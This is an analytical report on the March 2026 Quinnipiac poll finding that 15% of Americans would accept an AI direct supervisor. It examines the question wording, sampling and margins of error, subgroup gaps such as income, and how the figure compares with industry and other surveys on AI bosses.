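# Americans' willingness to work under an AI supervisor in the March 2026 Quinnipiac poll

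## What did Quinnipiac ask, and what did Americans answer?

In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked American adults, "Would you be willing or unwilling to have a job where your direct ..." Fifteen percent said they would be willing, 80% said they would be unwilling, and 5% did not know or gave no answer. This was question 36 of *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac's telephone survey of 1,397 adults about how Americans use AI and what they think of it.

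An AI supervisor, in that question, is an AI program that is a worker's direct boss. Algorithmic management is a broader term for using software to do all or part of what human managers used to do, such as assigning, scheduling, monitoring or evaluating work. A supermarket uses algorithmic management if software drafts the weekly rota for a human manager to approve, but its workers don't have an AI supervisor. AI agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, such as checking an expense claim and approving it. An agent can be a worker's tool, colleague or boss, and people seem to care a good deal about which. According to Workday's *Research Reveals 75% of Employees Are Ready to Work with AI* (2025), a release from a company that sells software for managing both staff and agents, 75% of workers were comfortable teaming up with AI agents but only 30% were comfortable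 having one as their manager.

### How Quinnipiac made the poll

Interviewers spoke to the 1,397 adults, 800 of them employed, between 19 and 23 March, and the university published the results on 30 March. Its School of Computing and Engineering and its School of Business collaborated on the survey, and professors from both commented on the findings in the release. The university probably paid for the whole survey itself, since it funds its polls entirely, according to the method sheet for its national telephone survey in May (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

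The Quinnipiac University Poll's *Methodology* describes random digit dialling, in which a computer generates telephone numbers at random so that unlisted numbers can come up as well as listed ones. Live interviewers call landlines and cell phones, mostly between five and nine in the evening, and try a number at least three times if nobody answers. Respondents can choose to be interviewed in Spanish. In the May survey, which used the same basic method, 1,184 of the 1,316 interviews took place on cell phones. On landlines, interviewers asked for the adult in the household with the next birthday, which keeps whoever usually answers the phone from dominating the sample.

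All this is meant to produce a probability sample, which Bailey and Brick (2024), in *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys*, define as one in which every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. If you draw a thousand or so names fairly from a drum, they will be much like the full set, and you can calculate how far they are likely to differ from it. This calculation is the main benefit of probability sampling, according to *Sampling Methods for Political Polling* (2022), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research. Quinnipiac puts the margin of error for its full March sample at plus or minus 3.3 percentage points, so chance in sampling could not have produced an 80% refusal from a divided public.

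Many surveys on AI at work instead use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to answer questions, usually online. Nobody knows how likely a given American was to join such a pool. This matters more than usual in surveys about software, because people who volunteer for online surveys may be more comfortable with software than other Americans are.

Random dialling can still leave a sample unbalanced. Interviewers can reach a person who has both a landline and a cell phone by two routes, so people do not have quite the "equal chance" that Quinnipiac describes. Some people are also more likely than others to hang up. Quinnipiac therefore weights the answers, counting some respondents for more and others for less until the sample matches Census figures on gender, age, education, race and region. In May it also weighted by type of phone, party identification and the 2024 presidential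 vote. Weighting corrects imbalances in traits for which Quinnipiac has a benchmark. It would not fully correct an imbalance in attitudes to technology among people of the same age, schooling and politics, and the margin of error does not cover that risk either.

### What the wording covers

Quinnipiac asked about "a job", not about replacing the respondent's current boss with an AI, and 37% of respondents had no job. It did not specify the work, the pay or the alternative. A person who turns down an AI supervisor might reconsider if the job paid a third more or if the alternative were unemployment. So the 80% is best taken as a first reaction to an idea.

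Quinnipiac described an AI supervisor that assigns tasks and sets schedules. It didn't mention pay, evaluation, discipline or dismissal. It also didn't say whether workers could appeal to a human, an important omission because a "direct supervisor" could still have a human manager one level up. Nor did interviewers say how well the program did its job. They had defined AI only once, twenty questions earlier, as technology that lets computers do things humans typically do, including creating text and "making decisions". Respondents had to imagine the rest, so one may have pictured an app that assigns delivery shifts while another pictured a machine with the power to fire people.

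Details like these can change answers substantially. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from January 2003, when 68% of Americans said they favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. Support was 43% when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. The effect could be larger or smaller for a question about AI supervisors, but the 15% would probably have been lower if Quinnipiac had said the program could dismiss people, and higher if it had said a human manager could overrule the program.

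Question 36 also didn't ask how strongly people felt, or why. Someone with a mild preference for a human boss and someone who would quit rather than report to a machine both count as unwilling. Quinnipiac's question about concern over AI, by contrast, offered four levels, and the 80% who were concerned included 38% who were "very" concerned and 42% who were "somewhat" concerned. (The share unwilling to work under an AI supervisor was also 80%, but this is a coincidence, and the two groups need not be the same people.)

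The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Quinnipiac numbers its questions in the order interviewers ask them, so the question about an AI supervisor, number 36, came after thirty-five others, and nearly all of the last twenty were about AI. The three just before it concerned spotting fake videos, AI-generated images in political advertising, and whether the respondent had ever shared a video that later proved to be AI-generated. These topics were not neutral, and earlier questions can affect later answers. In December 2008, Pew found that 88% of people were dissatisfied with the state of the country when interviewers had just asked them about President Bush's performance, compared with 78% when they had not. Question order may therefore have raised the share of Americans unwilling to have an AI supervisor, but it is unlikely to have produced the majority. The largest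 order effect among Pew's examples is 15 points, and subtracting all of that would still leave about 65% unwilling.

People also shade their answers towards what seems acceptable, and Pew notes that they do so more when they are talking to an interviewer than when they fill in a form alone. Every Quinnipiac respondent talked to an interviewer, but it is not obvious which answer to question 36 would have seemed acceptable.

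### The refusal beside other answers in the poll

The same survey gives some idea of the mood in which people answered.

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Trust in information generated by AI | Most or almost all of the time 21%; only some of the time 49%; hardly ever 27% |
| Effect of AI on own day-to-day life | More harm than good 55%; more good than harm 34% |
| Effect of AI on the number of jobs | Decrease 70%; increase 7%; not much difference 18% |
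| Use of AI to help do own job (employed adults) | Yes 32%; no 67% |
| Concern that AI may make own job obsolete (employed adults) | Very or somewhat concerned 30%; not so or not at all concerned 69% |

In a second Quinnipiac University Poll survey, also titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and released on 30 September, 53% still expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

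Quinnipiac did not publish the breakdown needed to test whether people refused an AI supervisor because they distrust AI. Its tables divide the answers to question 36 by categories such as party, age and income, but not by trust in AI, use of AI or expected harm. Still, the totals set some minimum overlaps. About 69% of adults had used AI tools for at least one purpose, since 27% volunteered that they never had and 4% gave no answer. With 80% unwilling to work under an AI supervisor, at least 49% of adults must have used AI and also been unwilling to work under it. Similarly, 34% expect AI to do more good than harm in their lives, so at least 14% of all adults expect this and would still refuse.

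So unfamiliarity cannot be the main explanation, and pessimism about AI can be at most part of it. Seven in ten expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, so some people may have been thinking of something else, such as the human supervisor the program had replaced.

### The medical-scan question

Eleven questions before the one on supervisors, Quinnipiac asked the same people what they would prefer to rely on if an AI tool were proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. Most (81%) preferred a combination of the two, while 14% wanted only the human and 3% wanted only the AI.

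Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took this as a sign of the lack of trust in AI throughout the poll. Ticong (2026), in *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good*, linked it to the workplace under the heading "AI as a backup, not as the boss" and attributed both results to the same instinct. The scan question partly supports that reading, since 95% wanted a human involved, counting those who chose "a combination". But counted the same way, 84% wanted AI involved, and "a combination" doesn't specify which would be the backup. These answers don't suggest that people want AI kept out of serious decisions, at least once they have been assured that it works.

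If Quinnipiac had dropped the combination and made people choose between the AI and the human, the 81% would have had to pick one or decline to answer. The published result would have shown two opposed camps and hidden the fact that most people wanted both. Question 36 has that form. It had no option for, say, a program that draws up the tasks and the rota while a human manager can change them, and few people on the telephone will suggest an option that the interviewer has not read out. Suzer Gurtekin (2022), in *Effect of Branching Middle Responses in Dichotomous Polar Scales in Web Surveys*, reports that 11% to 49% of telephone respondents would pick a middle answer if they heard one but would not volunteer it. Even the low end is about twice the 5% who gave Quinnipiac no answer on supervisors. Wang and Krosnick, who analysed six telephone surveys, found that forcing people to pick a side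 made the data worse for some kinds of question, though the kinds they name do not include a choice between willing and unwilling.

This makes it likely, though not certain, that a mixed option would have drawn a sizeable group, but it gives little indication of how large. An AI that reads a scan provides a service to the patient, who can take the result to another doctor, while a supervisor has power over the worker. People might welcome an AI's reading of their scans and still object to taking orders from one, with or without a human alongside. The scan question also included a guarantee that the AI was better, and the supervisor question did not. The research on middle answers is only a loose guide too, because it mostly concerns midpoints on a scale, and a human and an AI managing together is a distinct arrangement rather than a midpoint. Some people who choose a midpoint also have no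 view, and *Middle alternatives revisited* treats "neither" as partly a way of saying "I don't know".

A person who would like a human and an AI to manage together can truthfully say they are unwilling to have an AI as their direct supervisor. If Quinnipiac had offered the mixed arrangement as an answer, that person would have moved out of the 80% without changing their mind, and some of the 15% would presumably have moved too. Even if the 80% is a fair measure of how many Americans reject an AI boss, it can therefore be a poor measure of how many reject AI in management. HCAMag's *Workers Are Using A.I. They Don't Trust* treats the two as the same when it draws lessons from question 36 for software that helps with scheduling, performance management and productivity monitoring. Much of that software works under a human manager, and Quinnipiac did not ask about it.

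A split sample would show whether the wording of question 36 affected the answers. Pew often writes two versions of a question and gives each to a random half of its respondents, so any large difference in the answers must come from the wording. Quinnipiac could have asked half its sample question 36 as it stands and the other half a version with a human manager who can overrule the program. Instead, it asked everyone the same version, and its release includes no earlier results for comparison.

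## Which groups are more willing, and which differences are real?

Quinnipiac asked everyone the same question, so comparing groups' answers is fair even if the question has faults. In every group, people unwilling to work under an AI supervisor outnumbered the willing by more than three to one. People in households with incomes under $50,000 were the most willing, at 20%, and the Silent Generation, born between 1928 and 1945, were the least willing, at 7%.

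| Group | Willing | Unwilling | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 15% | 80% | 5% |
| Republicans | 16% | 78% | 6% |
| Democrats | 12% | 84% | 4% |
| Independents | 14% | 84% | 3% |
| Men | 15% | 80% | 5% |
| Women | 14% | 81% | 5% |
| Four-year degree | 12% | 84% | 4% |
| No four-year degree | 16% | 79% | 6% |
| Gen Z (born 1997–2008) | 18% | 82% | 1% |
| Millennials (1981–1996) | 19% | 76% | 5% |
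| Gen X (1965–1980) | 12% | 83% | 5% |
| Baby boomers (1946–1964) | 13% | 80% | 7% |
| Silent Generation (1928–1945) | 7% | 78% | 15% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 20% | 75% | 5% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 11% | 84% | 5% |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 12% | 85% | 3% |
| Over $200,000 | 13% | 85% | 1% |
| White-collar workers | 11% | 88% | 1% |
| Blue-collar workers | 16% | 81% | 3% |

Some of these differences are probably due to chance, but Quinnipiac did not publish enough to show which. It gave margins of error for all adults and for employed adults, but neither margins nor sample sizes for the smaller groups, so readers have to estimate those margins themselves. (For its May poll, Quinnipiac offered subgroup margins on request.) By comparison, AP-NORC (2026), which interviewed 1,150 adults on the same five days in March, reported a margin of 4.0 points for the whole sample, 6.7 for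 its 377 Republicans and 8.8 for the 239 people who leaned towards neither party.

### From the published margin to a margin on the 15%

Quinnipiac University's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains the margin of error with a candidate who has 40% support in a poll with a margin of 3 points. The candidate's true support is then likely to be between 37% and 43%. For a simple random sample, the formula at 95% confidence is:

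margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of people giving a particular answer and n is the number interviewed. Pollsters usually quote the margin of error for p = 50%, where it is largest. For 1,397 people, that margin is 2.6 points, but Quinnipiac reported 3.3.

The extra comes from the design effect, the factor by which weighting and the sampling method reduce a survey's effective sample size. Weighting does this by making the result depend more on what a few people happened to say. The Argument's *How our surveys work* gives an extreme case from 2016, when the USC/Daybreak tracking poll greatly overstated Donald Trump's support among Black voters because one participant's answers sometimes counted 30 times as much as the average respondent's.

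Running the formula backwards from 3.3 points gives an effective sample of about 880:

n = 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.033)² ≈ 880

Quinnipiac's 1,397 interviews were about as informative as 880 from a simple random sample. The design effect was therefore 1,397 / 880, or about 1.6, which is ordinary. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reported a design effect of 1.67 and a margin of error of 3.48 points for a survey of 1,320 adults. For a poll of 1,569 adults, Quinnipiac University (2024) reported a margin of 2.5 points without the design effect and 3.3 with it. Quinnipiac's AI poll of April 2025 also had a margin of 2.5 points, but that matches the formula without a design effect, so it doesn't mean the 2025 poll was more precise than the March 2026 poll.

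The margin on the 15% itself is a little smaller, because answers far from 50% vary less from sample to sample:

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 880) ≈ 0.024

The margin of error is 2.4 points, so the share of adults who would say they were willing is likely between about 13% and 17%. This range accounts only for sampling error.

### White-collar and blue-collar workers

Blue-collar workers were 5 points more willing than white-collar workers, 16% to 11%. Judging that gap requires knowing roughly how many of each Quinnipiac interviewed. Of the employed respondents, 39% called their job white-collar, 34% blue-collar and 25% something else. The split was similar in April 2025 (41%, 32% and 23%), according to a trend document from Quinnipiac University (2026). For 800 employed people, the March percentages give about 310 white-collar and 270 blue-collar workers. The margin of error for employed adults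 was 4.3 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.5, so the two groups had effective sample sizes of about 200 and 175.

These sizes are approximate because the percentages are weighted and the 800 is a count of interviews. Employed people were 63% of the weighted sample but 57% of the people interviewed, and job types could have a similar mismatch. That mismatch wouldn't matter much here, since moving 50 interviews from either group to the other changes the final margin by less than half a point.

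The margin on a gap is larger than the margin on either group's figure, because both figures can be off, and in opposite directions. The calculation adds the two sources of error under the square root:

1.96 × √(0.11 × 0.89 / 200 + 0.16 × 0.84 / 175) ≈ 0.07

The 5-point gap in willingness between white-collar and blue-collar workers has a margin of error of about 7 points, so chance could explain it. If the two groups were equally willing, around 15% of polls like this one would still show a gap at least that large. The evidence of a difference in unwillingness is slightly stronger. The share who said they were unwilling was 7 points higher among white-collar workers, also with a margin of about 7. White-collar workers may well be somewhat more opposed to an AI supervisor, even though 49% of them used AI in their jobs, compared with 18% of blue-collar workers.

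TechRadar's *More and more workers say they'd be happy with an AI boss* opens by claiming that 15% of "American workers" would accept one, but that figure is for all adults, including the 37% who had no job. (The article says "Americans" further down.) Quinnipiac published no total for employed people, although its figures narrow it down a little. White-collar and blue-collar workers together contribute 9.7 points to the employed total (0.39 × 11 plus 0.34 × 16). For that total to reach 15%, about 20% of the remaining workers, who make up 27% of the employed, would have to be willing, a higher share than in either of those groups. That is possible, but a total of 13% or 14% is at least as plausible.

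### Income, age and the rest

The same method works for the other groups, but their sizes take more guesswork. The party estimates below use the shares from Quinnipiac's May poll, 22% Republican and 26% Democratic. The education estimates are based on about three in eight adults having a degree, a share inferred from the employment figures for people with and without degrees. Millennials and Gen X are each counted as a quarter of the sample.

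In the three higher income brackets, 11% to 13% of people were willing, compared with 15% overall, so roughly a third of respondents must have been in the lowest bracket, unless people who didn't state their income were unusually willing. The estimate that a quarter of respondents were in the next bracket up is a guess.

| Comparison | Gap in willingness (points) | Approximate margin on the gap (points) |
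|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 1 | 5 |
| Republicans and Democrats | 4 | 7 |
| No degree and degree | 4 | 5 |
| Blue-collar and white-collar | 5 | 7 |
| Millennials and Gen X | 7 | 7 |
| Under $50,000 and $50,000 to $100,000 | 9 | 6 |

Only the income gap is clearly larger than its margin of error. This doesn't depend much on the guessed bracket sizes, because it would hold as long as each of the two brackets contained at least 14% of the sample, which seems a safe assumption. Willingness is flat above $50,000 and differs only in the lowest bracket, rather than changing steadily with income.

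Two groups may still differ when the gap between them is smaller than its margin of error. The poll is compatible with Republicans being 10 points more willing than Democrats to work under an AI supervisor, or slightly less willing.

The age difference is harder to judge. Gen Z and millennials together were six or seven points more willing than the three older generations, with a margin of error of about 5 points on that gap. But splitting the generations between millennials and Gen X seems natural only after seeing the results, and the pattern is less clear among those who said they were unwilling, who made up 82% of Gen Z and 80% of boomers. Gen Z adults were both more willing than average and slightly more unwilling, because almost all of them gave an answer.

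The Silent Generation had the lowest share willing to work under an AI supervisor, at 7%, but 15% of the group gave no answer and the share who were unwilling was slightly below average. The group was also very small. If one respondent in twenty belonged to it, its effective sample size was about 44, and 7% of that is about three people. Everyone in it was about 80 or older, so a question about taking a job was presumably rather abstract for them.

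### The risk in picking out the largest gap

When two groups are equally willing, the gap between them in a poll will still exceed its 95% margin of error one time in twenty. That is acceptable for a single comparison chosen in advance. Quinnipiac's breakdown allows 22 comparisons between groups of the same kind, such as two parties or two income brackets, and ten of these are between generations. Even if there were no real differences, we should expect about one of the 22 gaps to exceed its margin. Testing only the most striking gap in the table doesn't avoid this problem, because picking it out in effect tests all 22.

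A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. With 22 comparisons, this widens every margin of error by just over half. The margin on the income gap grows from about 6 points to nearly 10, slightly more than the gap of 9. The correction is too strict here because the comparisons overlap (three involve the lowest bracket) and the lowest bracket differs from the other three in the same direction. The income difference is therefore probably real, but a second poll would be better evidence than further analysis of this one. The age difference is weaker, and the differences by party, sex, education and job type are too small for a poll of this size to establish.

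Large majorities in every group were unwilling to work under an AI supervisor, so HCAMag's summary of the poll, which called the refusal "consistent across generations, income levels and job types", is half right. But unwillingness ranged from 75% in the lowest income bracket to 88% among white-collar workers. That 13-point gap probably overstates the true difference, because these are the extremes of eighteen groups, and chance would produce some spread even if every group held the same view. Still, the margin of error for the difference between these two groups is only about 7 points, and the evidence of a difference is strongest for income, where HCAMag reported none.

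### Why might people on lower incomes be more willing?

Lower-income Americans' greater willingness doesn't seem to come from liking AI more. In the March poll, 60% of people with household incomes under $50,000 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 41% of those above $200,000. Quinnipiac had found a similar divide in April 2025. In the March poll, 36% of the lowest income group also said they could hardly ever trust information from AI, compared with 17% of the highest, and the lowest group was about twice as likely as any other to want only a human reading their medical scans. In a poll by Ipsos and the liberal group Groundwork Collaborative, 19% of workers earning under $50,000 expected AI to make their jobs better, compared with four in ten of those earning $100,000 or more, according to Semafor's *AI exacerbates class divide, progressive poll shows*.

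One hypothesis is that people on low incomes have more experience of jobs where someone else sets their hours and assigns their tasks. If a distant manager or a piece of software already does this, an AI supervisor may seem like a smaller change. The higher willingness among blue-collar workers would fit this hypothesis, but that gap could be due to chance. Another hypothesis is that people who badly need a job are less ready to rule one out. "Willing" might then mean that they would tolerate an AI supervisor rather than like one.

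Both explanations are guesses, and Quinnipiac's tables aren't detailed enough to test them. Many people in low-income households are retired or studying and may not have a supervisor. Younger adults also tend to earn less, so the income and age gaps may partly be the same gap. Quinnipiac could begin to separate these explanations by reporting answers by income within each age group, and among employed people only.

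## Do other surveys agree, and is acceptance growing?

The 15% in Quinnipiac's March poll is a single figure, so it can't show that acceptance of an AI boss is growing. Two articles based on it claimed growth anyway. TechRadar's headline referred to "more and more workers", and ARY News' *AI Manager Role Accepted by 15 Percent of Americans in New Poll* (2026) opened by claiming that Americans are "increasingly" ready to replace their manager with a chatbot. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reported the same answers under the heading "Four out of five reject AI as a boss".

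There doesn't seem to be an earlier figure. A trend document from Quinnipiac University (2026) gives old and new results for thirteen questions that the March poll repeated, and the question about an AI supervisor isn't one of them.

The real increase TechRadar reported was in the share of employed people concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, which rose from 21% to 30% in a year. ARY News supported its claim by pointing out that companies such as Workday have introduced AI agents. That is evidence of what software companies sell, which employers can buy whether or not their workers approve.

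Quinnipiac polled 1,202 adults about AI from September 24 to 27, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. It repeated some of its March questions, including one about building an AI data centre in the respondent's community, which 72% opposed, up from 65% in March. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that result and others on safety standards and trust in AI companies' leaders, but doesn't mention AI bosses. No other 2026 poll seems to have repeated Quinnipiac's wording on AI bosses either.

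### What happened to general attitudes

Americans became more negative about AI between spring 2025 and spring 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, and the share expecting it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. The share expecting more harm than good then fell to 53% in September, which the Quinnipiac University Poll described as "little changed". The difference between two polls with this many respondents has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the 11-point rise is almost certainly real, but the 2-point fall could easily be chance.

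Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, found a similar rise. The share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good went from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. But it had been 40% in 2023, so opinion seems to have improved and then worsened. Gallup's figures are well below Quinnipiac's, probably because Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal harm and good. In 2026, 52% chose that answer, which leaves at most 9% who thought AI does more good than harm. Quinnipiac, which offered no middle answer, found that 34% expected more good than harm.

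The other evidence on general attitudes is mixed. Saad (2026) reported in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers worried technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 39% expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next ten years, with no real change between spring and summer.

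None of these questions measures willingness to work under an AI supervisor. The answers make growing acceptance only somewhat less plausible, because Americans have been using AI more while becoming more pessimistic about it. The share who had used it to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% over the same period. After a year of using AI, someone could expect more harm from it in general than before and still mind less if it set their shifts.

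### Surveys that ask about AI bosses

Several companies have asked workers about AI bosses, and most found more acceptance than Quinnipiac did.

In Workday's survey, 30% of respondents said they were comfortable having an AI agent as their manager, still a minority but twice Quinnipiac's 15%. Hanover Research conducted the survey for Workday in May and June 2025. Workday calls the respondents "employees" and "workers", but describes them in a note at the end of its release as 2,950 full-time "decision-makers and software implementation leaders", 706 of them in North America. Many of them presumably choose or install workplace software, and may be likelier to put an AI agent in charge of others than to report to one.

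Workday's *Sharp Contrast Revealed* (2025) reports that in Singapore, 83% of respondents to the same survey were comfortable teaming up with AI agents, but only 8% were comfortable having one as their manager. The survey had 1,031 respondents from the Asia-Pacific region, an unstated number of them Singaporean, so the 8% may be based on a fairly small sample.

Resume Now, an online résumé builder, surveyed more than 900 US workers for a report it published in August 2025. It found that 34% would prefer an AI manager and 62% a human one, according to HR Dive. HR Dive also cites a survey by CalypsoAI, which sells security software for AI systems, in which 38% said they would rather have an AI manager than a human one.

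Resume Now's respondents seem to have held quite mixed views. Two-thirds thought AI-led management would make the workplace fairer and more efficient, but 64% said only humans could motivate a team. CPA Practice Advisor's *RoboBossing* reports that just 19% would trust an AI to resolve team conflicts. These results could support conflicting headlines. HRreview's *Move over, human bosses* is subtitled "Most staff want AI in charge", but the article reports that 62% would rather have a human boss.

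Two older surveys are useful mainly as history. Oracle, which sells business software, reported in *From Fear to Enthusiasm* (2019) that 64% of workers across several countries, and 57% in the United States, would trust a robot more than their manager. Later, when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, the company Business Name Generator found that a fifth of US and UK workers thought a robot would do a better job than their boss and would welcome an AI manager, according to Tech.co's *1 in 5 Workers Would Trade Their Boss for AI*.

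The lowest acceptance figure comes from the technology newsletter Daily Tech Insider, which asked its readers in August 2026 whether they would work for an AI boss. It had recently covered an experimental AI store manager that had helped to fire someone. According to eWeek's *85% Reject an AI Boss* (2026), 85.4% said no, 1.3% were ready to, and 13.4% said maybe, but only with human oversight and a right of appeal.

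| Wording | Who answered | Result | What a "yes" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to have a job with an AI program as direct supervisor | Quinnipiac University Poll: US adults, March 2026 | 15% | The person would not rule the job out |
| Comfortable having an AI agent as manager | Workday: decision-makers and software leaders in three world regions, mid-2025 | 30% | The idea doesn't bother the person much |
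| Would prefer an AI manager to a human one | Resume Now: US workers, 2025 | 34% | AI beats whatever human manager the person has in mind |
| Would rather have an AI manager than a person | CalypsoAI: 2025 | 38% | As above |
| Would trust a robot more than their manager | Oracle: workers in several countries, 2019 | 64% | The person's manager compares badly with a robot in some respect |
| Would work for an AI boss, with a conditional answer on offer | eWeek: newsletter readers, August 2026 | 1.3% yes, 13.4% maybe | The person needs no safeguards |

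Across these questions, 15% were willing to take a job under an AI, 30% were comfortable with an AI manager, and 34% or 38% preferred one to a human. If the same people had answered all the questions consistently, the share willing would be at least as large as the other two, because anyone who prefers an AI manager should also be willing to work under one, and people often take jobs that make them uncomfortable.

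The gap may exist partly because questions comparing AI with human managers remind people of a bad manager they have had. Quinnipiac's question didn't mention human managers. Some of the companies also surveyed only workers, but that can't explain much, because roughly 13% to 15% of employed people in Quinnipiac's poll were willing. Much of the gap probably comes from who the companies surveyed and how.

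Trust doesn't fit anywhere in this order. A worker can trust a robot more than their manager to add up their hours correctly and still not want to take orders from it. In Singapore, 84% of workers in Oracle's survey would trust a robot more than their manager, while six years later 8% of Workday's respondents were comfortable with an AI agent as their manager. The samples differ, and opinion may have changed somewhat, but the gap is surely this large mainly because the companies asked about different things. Productivity, the subject of Cawley's *A third of workers believe having an AI boss would make them more productive* (2026), doesn't fit the order either. People might expect to get more done under an AI boss because it would monitor them constantly.

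### Who answered, and who paid

HR Dive doesn't describe how Resume Now and CalypsoAI found their respondents, but companies that commission surveys like these usually buy answers from an opt-in panel, whose volunteers can differ from other Americans. In an extreme example, YouGov had an AI interviewer ask Americans what they thought of AI. People who hate talking to machines would have declined to take part, and YouGov warned that its participants were not nationally representative because they had opted in to chatting with the interviewer.

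Panels can also attract people who answer carelessly, since members usually earn a small reward for each survey. Careless answers inflate the share giving an unpopular answer. Suppose 15% of people are truly willing to have an AI boss, but a tenth of the panel picks "willing" or "unwilling" at random:

0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 50% = 18.5%

More than half of the panel would have to answer at random to raise the figure from 15% to Resume Now's 34%, so careless answers could explain only a small part of the difference.

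However, opt-in samples aren't always far off. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 adults that the market research company PureSpectrum ran in July 2026 with a nonprobability sample. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population on eight traits, including internet use. They found that 72% of adults had used a major AI tool, close to the roughly 69% in Quinnipiac's March poll.

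The two surveys agree less about AI use at work. Among employed adults, 44% said they used AI for work in the Rutgers survey, compared with 32% in Quinnipiac's poll four months earlier. The Pew Research Center (2025), which uses a panel recruited by random sampling, found in September 2025 that 21% of workers did at least some of their work with AI. Use was growing over this period and each organisation worded its question differently, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap is due to differences between the samples.

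Opt-in samples aren't always more favorable to AI, either. Readers of a technology newsletter, who are presumably more interested in software than most people, were less willing to work for an AI boss than Quinnipiac's respondents were.

Workday sells software for managing agents, so it benefits if employers believe that their staff will welcome agents as colleagues. As the sponsor, it could shift the results without falsifying anything, because it chose whom to ask, what to ask and which result to put in the headline. Workday claims in its release that "exposure to AI agents drives trust", citing the finding that 36% of respondents who were still exploring agents trusted their organisation to use them responsibly, compared with 95% of those further along. But organisations may have got further along because people already trusted them, and some respondents probably ran the projects they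 were vouching for.

If using AI makes people trust it, as Workday claims, acceptance of AI supervisors might well rise as agents spread. In Quinnipiac's polls, use of AI grew between April 2025 and March 2026, but the share of people who trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time went from 22% to 21%. This is only weak evidence against Workday's claim, because trust in what AI writes differs from trust in an employer.

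Sponsors can also bias results against AI. The Ipsos survey for the liberal group Groundwork Collaborative used a probability-based panel, so its sample was probably better than the software companies' samples. According to NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026), two-thirds of workers expected AI to make things worse for them by eliminating jobs and increasing the pressure on workers. But even with a good sample, a sponsor can ask mainly about the harms that concern it.

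Resume Now's interests are less clear. A later survey by the company found that 59% of workers expected employers to use AI to cut jobs and costs in 2026, according to Trade and Industry Development's *59% of Workers Expect Employers to Use AI to Cut Jobs*. That finding does little to promote AI. A résumé company probably gains most from press coverage, and a surprising result gets coverage whether or not it favors AI.

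### Independent surveys about AI that judges workers

Quinnipiac's poll seems to be the only independent 2025 or 2026 survey of a probability sample of Americans to include a question about working under an AI. The closest other surveys cover AI that hires, monitors or evaluates people.

Pew Research Center's 2023 *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* is the most detailed of these surveys, though it's now rather old. Construction Dive reports that 71% of Americans opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions, 70% opposed using it to analyse employees' facial expressions and 61% opposed using it to track workers' movements. Most people either opposed using AI to help decide promotions and dismissals or were unsure about it.

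Pew also asked a question similar to Quinnipiac's, about whether people would take up a job. Almost two-thirds of Americans would not want to apply to an employer that used AI in hiring decisions, according to TechSpot's *Most people don't want a company AI to do the hiring*. Quinnipiac found more resistance three years later, but that isn't evidence of a trend, because dealing with an AI supervisor every day is different from dealing with hiring software once.

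People can object to AI in these roles without thinking it would do a bad job. Nearly half of Pew's respondents thought AI would be better than humans at treating all applicants the same way. Similarly, many more of Resume Now's respondents expected AI to make management fairer than wanted an AI manager.

The Rutgers researchers asked about hiring more recently and separated assistance from control. Fewer than one in ten adults would let AI make the final hiring decision without human supervision, and another 34% would let it assist, so less than 44% would accept AI in hiring at all. In Resume Now's survey, 73% supported using AI in decisions about hiring, firing and budgeting. Some of that gap may arise because Resume Now surveyed only workers and used looser wording, since "using AI in decisions" could mean having it summarise applications. Still, the results differ by about 30 points on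 fairly similar questions, so it would be unwise to read much into a 15-point difference between surveys with different questions about AI bosses.

The Rutgers and newsletter results also give a rough idea of how Americans might have answered Quinnipiac's question if it had included an option with a human in charge. About a third of adults in the Rutgers survey chose the option to let AI assist with hiring, and 13.4% of the newsletter's readers chose the option with human oversight and appeal rights. In both cases, far more people chose the milder option than full AI control, but they were not a majority. However, neither question describes a human and an AI managing someone together, and the newsletter's readers chose whether to take part.

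### Which figures can be compared?

Comparisons within a single survey are the safest, because the same people answered at the same time, for the same sponsor. Workday's respondents were far more comfortable with AI agents as colleagues than as managers, both overall and in Singapore, and the Rutgers respondents were far more willing to let AI assist with hiring than to let it decide. These surveys had different sponsors and biases, so the pattern they share is more likely to be real. It is also consistent with an AP-NORC poll, described in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), in which eight in ten Americans said the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control.

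Comparing the headline figures across surveys is much riskier. In date order, the figures for American acceptance are 57% in 2019, 20% a few years later, between 30% and 38% in 2025, 15% in March 2026 and 1.3% in August 2026. A claim based on these figures that acceptance had collapsed would be no better founded than TechRadar's claim that it was growing.

The surveys agree that only a minority favor AI bosses. Even in Resume Now's results, respondents preferred human managers by 28 points. The surveys disagree about how small the minority is. For American adults, Quinnipiac's 15% is the best available estimate, because it comes from a probability sample run by a pollster with no AI product to sell. The higher figures from Workday, Resume Now and CalypsoAI aren't good reasons to raise that estimate much.

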